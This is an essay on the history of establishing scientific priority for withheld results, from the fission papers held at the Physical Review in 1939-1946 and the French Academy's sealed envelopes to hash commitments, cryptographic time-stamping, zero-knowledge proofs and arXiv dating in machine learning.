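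Wigner wrote to Dirac to get support for Blackett's efforts. He explained that the organisers intended the same arrangement for other American papers on the subject, and that the matter was urgent, partly because Americans might suffer if they alone kept quiet. A received date at the *Physical Review* would not remove this danger unless scientists abroad honoured it, and nobody had asked them to promise that they would. The telegrams contained a request for silence and an offer of manuscripts in return, but nothing about how to settle a dispute over priority.

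### What the first hold cost

After the French refusal, Columbia released its letters. Szilard cabled Joliot that Columbia would now publish the papers "previously sent to Physical Review", again reminding him that they were not new. The letters came out on 15 April, the date given in Mitchell's notice.

Columbia probably lost no priority by waiting. Without the hold, the letters would have come out on 1 April, still two weeks after the first French note. Szilard and Zinn's estimate of the number of neutrons was delayed but still appeared a week before the French estimate. So we can't tell from this episode whether physicists would have honoured a received date over an earlier publication.

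On 5 July Szilard wrote to Joliot that he regretted the failure to arrange a "universally accepted policy" on publication. But he thought nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions in print, and that physicists might still halt certain types of publication later, if necessary, as "a sort of second line of defense".

### Szilard's reactor paper

Szilard was the first to use that second line. He sent Tate a short letter for publication on February 6, 1940, and a full article on February 14. Both argued that a chain reaction could sustain itself in uranium combined with carbon. According to Weart, the article included elaborate calculations of how a reactor would behave, and if the journal had printed it, it would have greatly encouraged reactor work in other countries.

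Szilard first asked Tate to have the printer hold the letter until Szilard sent a telegram. He wrote that the government had shown some interest in the subject, so someone should, as a courtesy, make inquiries in Washington before the letter appeared. Mitchell preferred to keep the manuscript in her New York office until Szilard released it, because special instructions for one paper would complicate the printer's work.

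The routine for recording a paper's date could itself reveal secrets. Tate's office mailed the receipt to Szilard's hotel on an open card bearing the paper's title, "Divergent Chain Reaction in Systems Composed of Uranium and Carbon". Anyone who handled the card could see that Szilard had carbon in mind as a moderator, and carbon's suitability was one of the facts that he and Pegram most wanted to keep from Germany that spring. The referee would see much more, and Szilard suggested only that Tate might warn the referee that the government could ask for a delay.

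Szilard remembered that he also submitted the paper to press the government to act. It had given him almost no help since October, and he told Einstein that the best thing he could do was to go "definitely on record" that a reactor of uranium and graphite (a form of carbon) would work. He would publish his results unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action. Einstein put this in a letter that the economist Alexander Sachs passed to President Roosevelt, who suggested another meeting of the Uranium Committee. Szilard had also taken the paper to Pegram, who went to see an admiral, and the admiral had begun to press for a meeting too.

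Szilard's letter to Tate of 14 February was much milder. He wrote that there was "just a chance" of a request for delay, and that he did not think one very likely. He may have been reassuring an editor who might not want to review a paper he could not print. But if Szilard remembered the plan correctly, the article was at this stage a threat to publish rather than an example of restraint. The threat worked only because a respectable journal had the manuscript and could print it within weeks. The plan gave him a date and put pressure on the government, while leaving him free to decide later whether to publish.

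In February Szilard could have released the paper with one telegram, but by early April he was telling Tate to wait until he had definitely heard from the administration that it had no objection. At the committee's meeting later that month, officials asked him to defer publication. On 23 May he passed the request on to Tate, explaining that it came from Briggs, and asked him to hold both manuscripts until nobody objected any longer. He warned that this might take considerable time.

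Tate meanwhile had treated the article as an ordinary submission. In April he told Szilard that the *Physical Review* would publish it, but asked him to shorten it and suggested changing parts in light of recent experiments. Szilard agreed to shorten it, but thought he should perhaps leave the new experiments out. If printing took a long time, he could mention them in a short note added in proof. This was sensible, because a received date is evidence only of what the paper contained on that date. Updating a withheld paper weakens the claim that the date is supposed to protect, but leaving it unchanged eventually means publishing something out of date.

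### Anderson's thesis and Turner's letter

Szilard got two other physicists to withhold papers that spring. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons. The thesis was already in proof, one step from publication.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238". He had worked out that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and turn in several steps into a new element that should itself split. Weart calls this the prescription for the easiest route to an atomic bomb, although Turner did not realise it. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort to withhold such papers was under way. Turner then asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing his paper.

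The implication was only half true. Briggs had asked for a delay to Szilard's papers, but there was no general policy, and Szilard had just told Tate that he would have to consult his colleagues about adopting one. Szilard could stop Turner's paper because Turner had sent him a copy, but not papers he had not heard of, and on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed the Berkeley letter on neptunium, which reported the first step of the process Turner had described.

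Turner might have needed his paper's submission date to show that he had the idea first. According to Smyth, Cockcroft wrote to the British scientific liaison officer in Washington on 28 December 1940, suggesting that plutonium was worth investigating. The letter was passed to Lawrence at Berkeley. Turner had sent his paper to the journal seven months earlier, but it was not in print, so only people who had seen it knew that he had already had the idea.

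### What Breit offered authors

Breit's committee replaced these private requests with a regular procedure that also provided for authors' credit. In June 1940, Breit wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive ones to a limited number of workers. Breit said he expected to publish these papers eventually, in a book or in some other form, each with its original date and a suitable acknowledgement of its authors' public spirit.

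These terms were close to what Szilard's circle had proposed to the French, except for the acknowledgement, which was new. It would give scientists credit for keeping quiet as well as for the discovery. This treated silence as a service in itself, which it is not in Strevens's account of the priority rule. But this was only a promise from the chairman of a voluntary subcommittee, who could not say when the things he expected would happen.

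Smyth describes the committee, which belonged to the National Research Council and covered every field of possible military interest. Breit chaired its uranium subcommittee, whose members included Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Wigner. An editor in doubt about a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to all the members and then told the editor whether to print it. Because the committee dealt with American journals generally, an author could no longer avoid a hold at the *Physical Review* by submitting to another American journal whose editor had agreed to the plan.

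Recording the date a journal received a paper and delaying its printing could not do much to protect American authors' priority against journals abroad. By then, however, the war had made foreign rivals less of a threat than they had been at the end of March 1939, when Wigner wrote to Dirac. Scientists in Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission, and France was about to fall.

The procedure had two drawbacks for authors. They had to show the subcommittee results they could not publish, and several of its members worked on uranium themselves. Nobody seems to have accused a member of taking an idea, but an author outside this circle had to trust them. The second drawback was that authors whose minor results the committee let through as harmless got credit at the normal time, while those who had found something dangerous had to wait for credit for an important discovery that could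 have made their names.

Smyth judged the arrangement very successful in preventing publication. He also noted that it soon received very few papers, because most American physicists went into war work. In 1945 he hoped that journals could publish at least some of the withheld papers after the war, so that their authors would get "proper professional credit".

### The release of 1946

Tate began to release the papers in the spring of 1946. On 5 March he sent a group of them for publication, gave Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, a list of 18 letters and articles, and offered him a chance to stop them. Robert Garisto, the society's chief letters editor, tells the story from letters in the society's files in *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024).

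Condon agreed with Tate that more delay would only hold up research. But he was nervous about what he called "spy scare hysteria", and wanted to be able to say that they had checked every possible way. He sent Tate to Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as head of the committee on declassifying the bomb project's reports. Tolman replied on 4 April that a withheld article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had a legal duty to consult anyone. He still thought it prudent for Tate to ask Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff, who was in charge of declassification. The files do not show whether Tate did. Tate had already told Tolman that it was probably too late to stop the letters, and many of the papers came out in the April issue.

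Szilard did not want to make the decision either. On 24 April he wrote to Tate that an author should not have to judge whether his own paper was safe to print, and suggested that Tate ask Tolman. Tate answered that Tolman did not want the responsibility either and was referring people to Ruhoff. Nobody had settled in 1940 who would decide when withheld papers could be printed, so six years later Szilard, who had held his back in the public interest, had to find someone willing to release it.

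APS News reports that the first plutonium letter reached the journal in January 1941, and it came out in April 1946, according to the journal's record for Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946). Sources disagree on when the second letter, which confirmed the discovery, arrived. APS News gives March 1941, while FRIB Nuclear Data Group's *239Pu*, an entry in a database on the discovery of isotopes, gives 4 December 1941. March is much more likely, because Los Alamos National Laboratory dates the first chemical identification of plutonium to 23–24 February 1941, and the team had sent in a further letter, on the properties of plutonium-239, by the end of May.

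Szilard's article has several dates too. He sent it to the journal with a letter dated 14 February 1940, the journal's card is dated the 19th, and in 1946 he thought the official date was the 16th.

| Paper | Sent or received | Printed | Delay | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia letters on fission neutrons | Sent 16 March 1939 | 15 April 1939 | One month, two weeks of it due to the hold | Weart; Tate and Mitchell |
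| Szilard's short letter on a uranium–carbon reactor | Sent 6 February 1940 | Szilard suggested dropping it in April 1946 | – | Tate and Mitchell |
| Szilard's full article on the reactor | Acknowledged 19 February 1940 | Still awaiting proofs in May 1946 | More than six years | Tate and Mitchell |
| Anderson's thesis on neutron absorption | In proof by late April 1940 | No date given | – | Weart |
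| Turner's paper on uranium-238 | Late May 1940 | No date given | – | Weart |
| First plutonium letter (Seaborg, McMillan, Kennedy, Wahl) | January 1941 | April 1946 | Five years and three months | APS News |
| Second plutonium letter (Seaborg, Wahl, Kennedy) | March 1941 | April 1946 | Five years and one month | APS News |
| Letter on plutonium-239 (Kennedy, Seaborg, Segrè, Wahl) | 29 May 1941 | October 1946 | Five years and four months | FRIB Nuclear Data Group |

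### What the date secured

The last letter in the table was an obvious one to withhold, because it reported that half a microgram of plutonium-239 had given a small but detectable rate of fission. The *Physical Review* printed it with a note explaining that the journal had received it on the date shown and that it was "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". The note was useful because authors supplied the dates on their own letters. With this date confirmed by the journal, readers could see that the discovery was five years old.

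The note also said that some passages had been cut to meet the declassification rules. Readers therefore could not see everything the journal had received in 1941, but nothing in the note suggested that the authors had added anything. Szilard likewise cut passages from his reactor article and kept his later comments separate, in an appendix and a new summary dated May 1946.

Breit's terms were partly met. The plutonium letters appeared with their original dates in an ordinary journal, which was probably better for their authors than a special book. Readers learned from the note that the letter had been withheld voluntarily, but the note contained no praise for anyone's public spirit. Smyth had congratulated the country's scientists on their cooperation the year before, but only collectively, which would not help any one of them get a post.

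Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in chemistry for their work, and they might well have won it without the received dates. There is no evidence that the prize committee relied on the dates. Smyth's report had discussed plutonium in some detail in August 1945, months before the letters came out, and by 1951 the letters had been in print for five years. There is also no sign that another group claimed to have made plutonium first, so there was no dispute for the dates to settle.

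None of these papers therefore tested the arrangement in the situation that worried Wigner, in which one group keeps quiet, another publishes the same result, and their colleagues have to decide whether the first group's received date counts. Scientists who delayed papers in 1940 and 1941 had little reason to fear that a rival would publish, because American rivals were under the same committee and most rivals abroad were also silent. When a rival did publish in the spring of 1939, the Columbia physicists were about to release their letters anyway.

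If such a dispute had arisen, an author who had delayed printing would have depended heavily on Tate. He or his staff had to record the date correctly, keep the manuscript for years and show it to nobody who might use it. Tate seems to have done his part well, and he consulted the authors before he printed their papers. But a French physicist in 1939 would still have had to accept an American editor's word that an American group had been first, based on a manuscript that no outsider had seen.

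### Credit without readers

Even when everyone trusts the submission date, an author gets little from a withheld paper until it appears. Nobody outside the closed circle can cite it, build on it or offer its author a job because of it. Szilard had hoped to compensate young physicists for the wait with extra pay, but Breit's terms did not include any.

Authors could also lose useful criticism. In 1939 Fermi, Szilard and Anderson believed they had shown that uranium in water would sustain a chain reaction, until Placzek visited and pointed out a mistake in their reasoning. Sending manuscripts to selected laboratories would preserve some of this criticism if the right critic received them. Placzek was one of the best-connected physicists of his time, but the organisers could not know in advance who would spot an error.

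By the time it was safe to print the papers, they contained little news. Tate told Tolman that he thought Smyth's report had already indicated everything in the letters. He meant this as an argument for printing them, and it was a good one, but it also showed that physicists had learned about plutonium from an official history before they could read the discoverers' own account. Szilard's 1940 calculation had also become dated. It would have been exciting at the time, but in 1946 he proposed a footnote to explain how it had been limited by ignorance of factors that physicists had since learned about.

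Szilard still cared about the paper's date. A few days after submitting it, he had found a mistake on page 21 and written a new page, but six years later he was not sure he had sent the correction to Tate. If he had not, the journal's received date would not cover the new page. In 1940 he had also made a photographic copy of the page and posted it to himself. On 20 May 1946 he sent this copy to Tate as proof, pointed out the postmark of 21 February 1940, and proposed changing the date of the whole paper to match.

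## Sealed deposit, from academy envelopes to cryptographic codes

The page Szilard posted to himself in February 1940 was a home-made sealed deposit. But anyone can post himself an unsealed envelope and fill it years later, so Tate had to trust Szilard as well as the postmark. Scientists in Paris could avoid most of this doubt by depositing the envelope with the Academy of Sciences, which had accepted such deposits since the eighteenth century. Joliot's group did this in the autumn of 1939, and the Royal Society in London later kept papers by Halban and Kowarski under seal. Authors can now get a similar proof from a short code, without giving the document to anyone.

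### How the Academy dates an envelope

The French term for the envelope is *pli cacheté*. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both chaired the Academy's commission on sealed envelopes, recount the history of these envelopes in Pour la Science (2013). They date the first deposit to 1735, when the Academy still examined machines and its approval gave an inventor the exclusive right to exploit one. The first envelope the commission opened, in 1976, begins with an inventor's fear that the workman building his machines will give away the design.

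Anyone may make a deposit. Only about 800 of the people who deposited some 7,000 envelopes from 1760 to 1960 were members of the Academy. Engineers, doctors and professors outnumbered members, and the depositors also included 400 military officers and 280 craftsmen.

The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) gives the current procedure. The author writes a name, an address and an optional title on the envelope, then sends it inside a second envelope to the Academy's permanent secretaries. The secretariat records the date of acceptance and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on a receipt for the author. Because the author keeps the receipt and the Academy keeps the envelope and register, neither can change the date alone.

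Authors who show the receipt can have the envelope back unopened. They must wait two years after the deposit to have it opened. The commission then breaks the seal, reads the contents and decides what to do with them, consulting outside experts if it wants to. All living co-authors must sign the request. An author's heirs can ask the commission to open an envelope but can't withdraw it, because the Academy wants to secure dead authors' priority for anything they may have contributed to science. After a hundred years, the Academy may open an envelope without a request and destroy what it sees no reason to keep.

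All this gives the author good evidence that the document existed by a certain day. That evidence cannot defeat a patent. Under a French law of 1844, an inventor could not claim priority from a sealed paper that a learned society opened after someone else had applied for the patent. The date also does not show that the contents are true, because nobody at the Academy reads them when they arrive.

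The physicist René Blondlot of Nancy used the system for a discovery that turned out to be an illusion. In 1903 he announced a new radiation, N rays, and other scientists rushed to study it. He presented 14 notes on the rays to the Academy's journal in 1903 and 1904, and for four of them he had first deposited an envelope with a very similar title. Other scientists deposited envelopes on N rays too. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, and Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. None of the depositors asked the Academy to open an envelope, since nobody wanted to dispute who had been first.

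### A kind of insurance

The Academy received more than 16,000 envelopes between 1735 and 1983, and depositors asked for only a small fraction to be opened or returned. Carosella and Buser suggest that an envelope mattered to its author only if a rival claimed the discovery before the author had published it. Lavoisier, Becquerel and Poincaré all left envelopes they never needed.

An envelope was most useful when it was opened quickly. In December 1846 the Academy registered one from Charles Jackson, an American, on using ether to make patients insensible to pain, and opened it on 18 January 1847. Jackson and another American, William Morton, both claimed the discovery, and the Academy relied on the envelope when it gave each of them a prize. Under the rules of 2004, Jackson would have had to wait until December 1848 to use this evidence.

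Louis Pasteur deposited a sealed envelope too late to prove that he was first. On 20 July 1869 he read an Austrian paper on a disease that was killing silkworms in the south of France. Six days later he deposited a reply "to avoid any priority debate", as he put it, with photographs taken through a microscope. The envelope could show only how soon after the Austrians he had reached his conclusions. He published them in a book the next year, no dispute followed, and the envelope stayed shut until 1988.

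Others wanted to keep the contents secret for longer. The physician Duchenne de Boulogne, who studied muscles by stimulating them with electricity, sealed his early results while he was unknown and published only once he had some reputation. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited a method of training soldiers to shoot at moving targets, so that only the French army would benefit. So by 1939 the Academy had experience of keeping military secrets for scientists.

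### Envelope number 11,620

After France declared war on 3 September 1939, Joliot's group kept working but stopped sending out its results. Pierre Radvanyi, a physicist who did his doctorate under Joliot, mentions in Europhysics News (2009) that a sealed letter went to the Academy. Delime gives its number, 11,620, and its date, 30 October 1939.

The paper inside grew out of a problem that Kowarski had solved on 21 September. The group's measurements of fission neutrons in the spring did not agree with those it made in the summer, when it put uranium oxide and water in a copper sphere inside a larger tank of water. Kowarski realised that neutrons leaving the sphere could bounce off the surrounding water and come back in, and that some neutrons from the source never did anything useful. He worked out a way to calculate *k*, the number of further fissions that each fission causes, from quantities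 the group could measure. For a mass so large that no neutrons escape, the formula is

*k* = *η* · *ε* · *p* · *f*

Here *η* is the number of new neutrons for each slow neutron the uranium absorbs, and *ε* is a small correction for fissions caused by fast neutrons. The factor *p* is the probability that a neutron slows down without being captured by uranium-238, and *f* is the probability that the uranium, rather than the moderator, then absorbs it. Two more factors account for neutrons that escape through the surface.

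For natural uranium, *η* is about 1.3 and *ε* is close to 1, so the reaction can grow only if the product of *p* and *f* exceeds about three-quarters. Adding water raises *p*, because the neutrons slow down sooner, but lowers *f*, because ordinary hydrogen absorbs slow neutrons. On 7 October Kowarski used the theory to predict the result for a sphere 90 centimetres across. The experiment confirmed his prediction over the next few days, and *k* was well below 1.

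The sealed paper, which Kowarski said Joliot mainly wrote, concluded that a growing chain reaction was almost certainly impossible in a uniform mixture of hydrogen and natural uranium. It listed three ways around this. Enriching the uranium in its rare isotope raises *η*, keeping the uranium and moderator in separate pieces raises *p*, and replacing ordinary water with heavy water raises *f*. A German laboratory that read the paper could have skipped months of experiments on a design that would not work.

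The same Academy could have published the result quickly. Its journal, the *Comptes rendus*, printed short notes very fast and with rather loose checks, according to Nesvizhevsky and Villain (2017) in *The discovery of the neutron and its consequences (1930–1940)*. Perrin had openly discussed the critical mass in the journal earlier in 1939. By October the group could have the Academy record the date of the result without disclosing it to anyone.

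But physicists abroad could not tell that the French had stopped publishing. The group sent off its last open paper, written with Perrin, at the end of August, and it appeared in October, the month of the sealed deposit. Szilard was still discussing it with Fermi in February 1940. From the journals, a reader in New York would have thought the French were still publishing, which helps explain why Szilard was still unsure of their policy that April.

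The envelope's secrecy also depended on the security of one building. German troops occupied Paris in June 1940, after Halban and Kowarski had left with the heavy water and the group's latest results. If the envelope was still in the Academy's archives, the occupiers could have opened it at any time in the next four years.

The Academy opened the sealed deposit on 10 August 1948, at Kowarski's insistence. Fermi's first reactor had started nearly six years earlier, Smyth's report had been in print for three years, and the first French reactor would start four months later. Delime notes that the literature generally credits Kowarski's equation to Fermi, because the French published nothing during the war.

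Weart (1977), in *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, found that physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived the four-factor version of the formula at least six times, and that most of the groups then ignored it. French secrecy therefore did not keep the formula from Germany. An envelope dated October 1939 would be excellent evidence of who derived it first, but by 1948 physicists had learned the formula from others.

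### The papers at the Royal Society

When Halban and Kowarski reached London in June 1940, they wrote a summary of the Paris group's last work. According to Europhysics News, it ended by recommending two routes to nuclear energy. One was to use slow neutrons and slightly enriched uranium. The other was to hope that uranium-238 would turn into a new fissile nucleus, as Turner had suggested in May.

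They continued this work at Cambridge, and in 1941 the Royal Society began storing their papers under seal in its archive. Virginia Mills, an archivist at the Society, counts twelve papers, which covered the components of a reactor and the production of plutonium from uranium. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, wrote to ask the Society to keep one of them because it was "inadvisable" to publish it. The French news site Enerzine reported that there were five envelopes and Chadwick had sent two, so his request may not explain the whole deposit.

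The Society agreed to keep the papers sealed "until conditions allow" publication. Conditions probably allowed most of the material to be published by 1946, when the *Physical Review* printed the American letters on plutonium. But the phrase didn't specify a date or who would decide, and the envelopes stayed locked away for another sixty years. The physicist Brian Cox broke the seals on 31 May 2007, at an event for the 75th anniversary of Chadwick's discovery. Halban had died in 1964 and Kowarski in 1979. Even then the Society's staff took little notice of the papers, and Mills catalogued them only after someone in Norway wrote to ask about them.

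Tate had faced the same vague instructions at the *Physical Review*, but he had a journal to fill and a list of papers waiting for space. Archivists have no such reason to take out a sealed envelope, though the Academy's hundred-year rule guarantees that somebody will eventually look.

### What a forgotten envelope earns

| Envelope | Deposited | Opened | What the author gained |
|---|---|---|---|
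| Jackson, ether | December 1846 | January 1847 | A prize, while Morton received another |
| Pasteur, silkworm disease | July 1869 | February 1988 | Nothing he needed; he had published a book in 1870 |
| Bertolus, electric lamps | February 1901 | January 2010 | The interest of historians |
| Halban, Joliot and Kowarski, chain reactions | October 1939 | August 1948 | A date, but little credit for the formula |
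| Doeblin, probability | February 1940 | 2000 | Recognition as a pioneer, sixty years after his death |
| Halban and Kowarski, reactors and plutonium | From 1941 | May 2007 | The interest of historians |

Charles Bertolus of Saint-Étienne proposed replacing the carbon filaments of electric lamps with metals such as tungsten, two years before a Hungarian company patented a tungsten lamp. He was right that a hotter filament would give more light, but he did not explain how to draw brittle tungsten into a fine wire, which was the main difficulty. By 2010 nobody could benefit from settling his claim, and Carosella and Buser ask who except a historian would care who had the idea first so long ago.

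Sealed deposit worked better for Wolfgang Doeblin, though only after his death. Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, wrote his paper in cheap notebooks at the front. It dealt with an equation of Kolmogorov's that gives the probability of finding a diffusing particle in each position. He died a few months after depositing it. When his brother authorised its opening in 2000, mathematicians saw that he had anticipated later work, and they honoured him for it.

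The date was reliable in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. Doeblin's paper contained finished mathematics that specialists could check line by line and still found impressive. Bertolus had an idea that others had long since turned into a product. The French paper on chain reactions was also finished work, but reactor physicists already knew its main conclusions by the time anyone could read it.

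A deposit works by raising *d*, the probability in the earlier illustration that peers accept the author's date. These cases suggest that *d* falls the longer an envelope stays shut, because people come to associate the discovery with a rival. Carosella and Buser suspect that some authors hoped an envelope would help them when they later applied for a post, but a committee cannot judge a result it is not allowed to read.

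### Choosing between an envelope and an editor

In 1940, physicists who wanted to establish the date of a result without publishing it could use a sealed envelope deposited with an academy or a dated submission to a journal. The envelope kept the secret better, because the Academy's secretariat never needed to know what envelope 11,620 was about, while several people had handled Szilard's reactor paper at the *Physical Review*.

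The journal was better than the sealed deposit at finding mistakes, because a referee read the paper, while nobody could check a deposit until it was opened. In 1701 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli sent the Academy a sealed solution to a problem his brother Jakob had set, to stay closed until Jakob's solution appeared. The seal proved that Johann had not copied from his brother, but Johann's solution turned out to be wrong.

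Outsiders learn little whether an editor holds a paper back or an academy stores it in a sealed envelope. But the editor knows what the papers contain and can put authors who have found the same thing in touch with each other. Tate could have told two American groups that they were withholding the same discovery, while the Academy's secretaries could not have known this from two sealed, numbered envelopes.

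### Replacing the envelope with a code

Seventeenth-century astronomers sometimes claimed a discovery in public without revealing what it was. In 1610 Galileo circulated 37 jumbled letters that, in the right order, made a Latin sentence reporting that he had seen the highest planet, Saturn, as three bodies. Johannes Kepler rearranged the same letters into a greeting to the twin offspring of Mars, and concluded that Galileo had found two Martian moons. Because the letters could spell more than one message, Galileo could have cheated by rearranging them later to claim a different discovery.

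A hash commitment solves this problem. It uses a hash function, *H*, a fixed procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code. The author takes the document *m*, puts a long random string *r* in front of it, and publishes the code

*c* = *H*(*r*‖*m*)

where ‖ means that one is written directly after the other. The author keeps *r* and *m* secret. To claim the discovery later, the author reveals both, and anyone can run the same procedure and check that the result is *c*.

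The method must be *hiding*, meaning that nobody can learn anything about *m* from *c*, and *binding*, meaning that the author cannot find a different *r* and *m* that produce the same *c*. Galileo's anagram hid its meaning fairly well, but it was not binding.

Suppose a physicist in March 1939 had wanted to commit herself to the number of neutrons per fission, rounded to a whole number. With SHA-256, a standard modern hash function whose codes are 64 characters long, the bare digits give codes that begin like this:

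| Document | Start of its code |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |
| 4 | 4b227777 |

If she published the code for 2 on its own, a rival could run the four likely answers through the same function and see which one matched. A hash function is very hard to run backwards, but a rival who can guess the document doesn't need to. The same attack works on a longer document if the rival can guess all of it except one number.

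The random string prevents this. If her answer is 4 and *r* is 123, she publishes the code for 1234, which begins 03ac6742 and matches nothing in the table. Three digits are too few, because a rival could test all 1,000 possible strings with each of the four answers in a fraction of a second. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine testing a billion billion codes a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all with a single answer.

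She must also state the length of *r* in advance. Otherwise she could open the code for 1234 by claiming that *r* was 12 and her answer was 34. With the length fixed, she could change her answer from 4 to 2 only by finding another string that ends in 2 and has the same 64-character code. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

But cryptographers have broken older functions. In 2017 researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different files with the same code under SHA-1. An author who expects to keep a secret for decades should make a new commitment with a newer function before the old function becomes unsafe.

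### Who dates the code?

The code fixes what the document contained but carries no date. An author could post it on a personal website today and date it last year. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, then at the American research company Bellcore, addressed this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). One of their examples was an inventor who needs to prove when he first wrote down an idea.

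"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" begins with the digital equivalent of the Academy, a service that keeps a copy of each document and records when it arrived. The service could read its clients' secrets, would have to store a great deal, and might lose a file. Clients can avoid these problems by sending only a hash code of each document. The service adds the date to each code, signs the result and returns it as a certificate.

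That still leaves the possibility that the service will help a friend by signing a false date. Haber and Stornetta's answer was to link the certificates in a chain. In simplified form, if *cₙ* is the *n*th code to arrive and *tₙ* its time, the service calculates

*Lₙ* = *H*(*Lₙ₋₁*‖*cₙ*‖*tₙ*)

and puts *Lₙ* in the certificate. Each link depends on the one before it. Slipping a new code into last March's records would change every later link, and these would no longer match the certificates that other clients already hold. Clients can therefore check the service without trusting it. Haber and Stornetta later founded a company, Surety, that printed a code summarising its records in the *New York Times*, so that anyone who wanted to forge an old date would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

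A physicist in 1939 could have used such a system without an editor or an academy, but she would have been the only person with the document. The Royal Society's envelopes survived sixty-six years of neglect, whereas a code is useless if its author loses *r* or the exact text, or dies without telling anyone where they are. Changing a single comma would give a different code. Careful authors might therefore publish the code and also deposit the document and its random string in a sealed envelope.

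A time-stamp shows only that somebody had the document by a certain date. A colleague who stole a draft could put his own name on it and have it dated before the real author did. The Academy's envelope has the same weakness, although a depositor there must give a name and address.

### Proof without disclosure

Until the author opens a commitment, other scientists have no reason to believe it contains anything valuable. The author can sometimes give them a reason with a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure for convincing others that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

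In 1986 the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson described a zero-knowledge proof that uses commitments. Suppose someone claims to have coloured a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match, but does not want to show it. In each round she shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue throughout, and commits to each country's colour separately. A doubter picks one border, and she opens the commitments for the two countries it separates. He sees two different colours, but because of the shuffle he learns nothing about the rest of the map.

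If she were lying, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 50 borders, her chance of escaping detection would be at most 49/50 in any one round and about one in 24,000 over 500 rounds.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that the same approach works for any claim with a proof that a computer can check quickly. In principle, someone who found a dangerous computer program could prove that it does what they say without publishing it. This would protect their claim better than a hash code alone, because peers could be sure the discovery was real before agreeing to honour its date.

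The method would have helped much less in 1939, because the findings on fission neutrons rested on measurements, and a proof about numbers in a notebook cannot show that the numbers came from a real experiment. Szilard and Zinn could have proved that their estimate of two neutrons per fission followed from their pulse counts, but somebody would have had to visit the laboratory or repeat the work to confirm the counts.

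Managed access deals with this by letting selected people see the evidence. Researchers publish their claim and enough of the method for readers to understand it, while a custodian keeps the dangerous details. Anyone who wants those details must prove their identity and explain why they need them. Breit's 1940 plan to circulate sensitive papers to a few physicists was similar, but it kept the whole paper out of print.

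Managed access is much better for authors than a sealed deposit. Their names and the date are public at once, other scientists can cite them, and a hiring committee can count the paper, so they avoid most of the career damage from waiting and don't lose credit if another group overtakes them. But the paper also reveals that the result exists and roughly how they got it. When the existence of a result is itself the dangerous part, as it was with fission neutrons in March 1939, managed access comes too late. By April, when the remaining secret was a number, it might have suited both laboratories.

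### Ways a deposit can mislead

An unscrupulous author can deposit several rival guesses and open only the one that proves right. Suppose there are *N* equally likely answers and the author deposits *n* of them. Someone who knew nothing would have a correct one to open with probability *n*/*N*, while someone who knew the answer would certainly have one. A correct deposit therefore multiplies the odds that the author knew the answer by *N*/*n*. With four possible answers, a reader who began at even odds should become 80 per cent sure if the author made only one deposit and it was correct, 67 per cent sure if the author made two, and no surer than before if the author made four.

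Readers often cannot tell how many deposits someone made, so an author could deposit many guesses and reveal only the correct one. This is difficult at the Academy, which numbers every envelope in its register and now accepts only two a year from any author. But someone publishing hash codes under false names can make thousands. The best defence is to commit to a full account of the work, including data and methods, rather than only its conclusion. Someone might cover every plausible value for the number of neutrons with four deposits, but could not guess the full contents of Szilard and Zinn's paper.

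Publishing a code can also give away part of the secret. If Fermi had printed one in the *Physical Review* in March 1939, physicists would have guessed that it concerned uranium and that the result was interesting, since few people claim a failure. Szilard had drawn a similar conclusion that January from three words of a telegram. Authors can avoid this by getting a private time-stamp, or by having all their notebooks dated every week so that no particular code attracts attention. But a private time-stamp, like the Paris envelope, is invisible to other laboratories, so it does not reassure them that its owner is keeping quiet.

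The hardest case is a conflict with someone who published openly. Suppose one laboratory seals a result in March because it thinks publishing would be dangerous, and another finds the same result independently and publishes in May. If the first laboratory then opens its envelope and takes all the credit, the second loses its reward although it did nothing wrong and submitted its work to criticism. Scientists would also have a reason to seal every half-finished result and wait for somebody else to complete it. But if the envelope earns no credit, the first laboratory loses its reward because it tried to prevent harm.

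Sharing the credit, as the Academy did with its prizes for ether, seems the fairest solution, provided that the sealed paper contains the result. In the earlier illustration, a good chance of being treated as a joint discoverer made silence much more attractive. But the laboratories would need to know before they chose that credit would be shared, and the Académie des sciences guarantees depositors only the date. A journal could offer more by promising to print the sealed paper beside the open one if the depositor comes forward within a month.

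## Priority races among machine-learning researchers

The main machine-learning conferences already promise authors something similar. Reviewers should not reject a submission because a rival's paper appeared shortly before the submission deadline. This helps researchers whom a competitor beats by a few weeks, but does much less for someone who withholds a result for six months because it looks dangerous. At the companies that build the largest models, researchers often don't decide what gets published.

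### How a result gets its date

Most machine-learning papers appear first on arXiv, a free online archive where authors post manuscripts before peer review. The archive dates each version and keeps the old ones, so anyone can check what the first version contained. In 1939 a physicist could get a received date from a journal while the paper stayed in the editor's office, but an arXiv author gets a date only by making the paper public.

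The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hides authors' names from its reviewers. Its 2026 handbook still allows authors to post a copy with their names on it elsewhere, partly so that they can have "the date-stamp of a public preprint".

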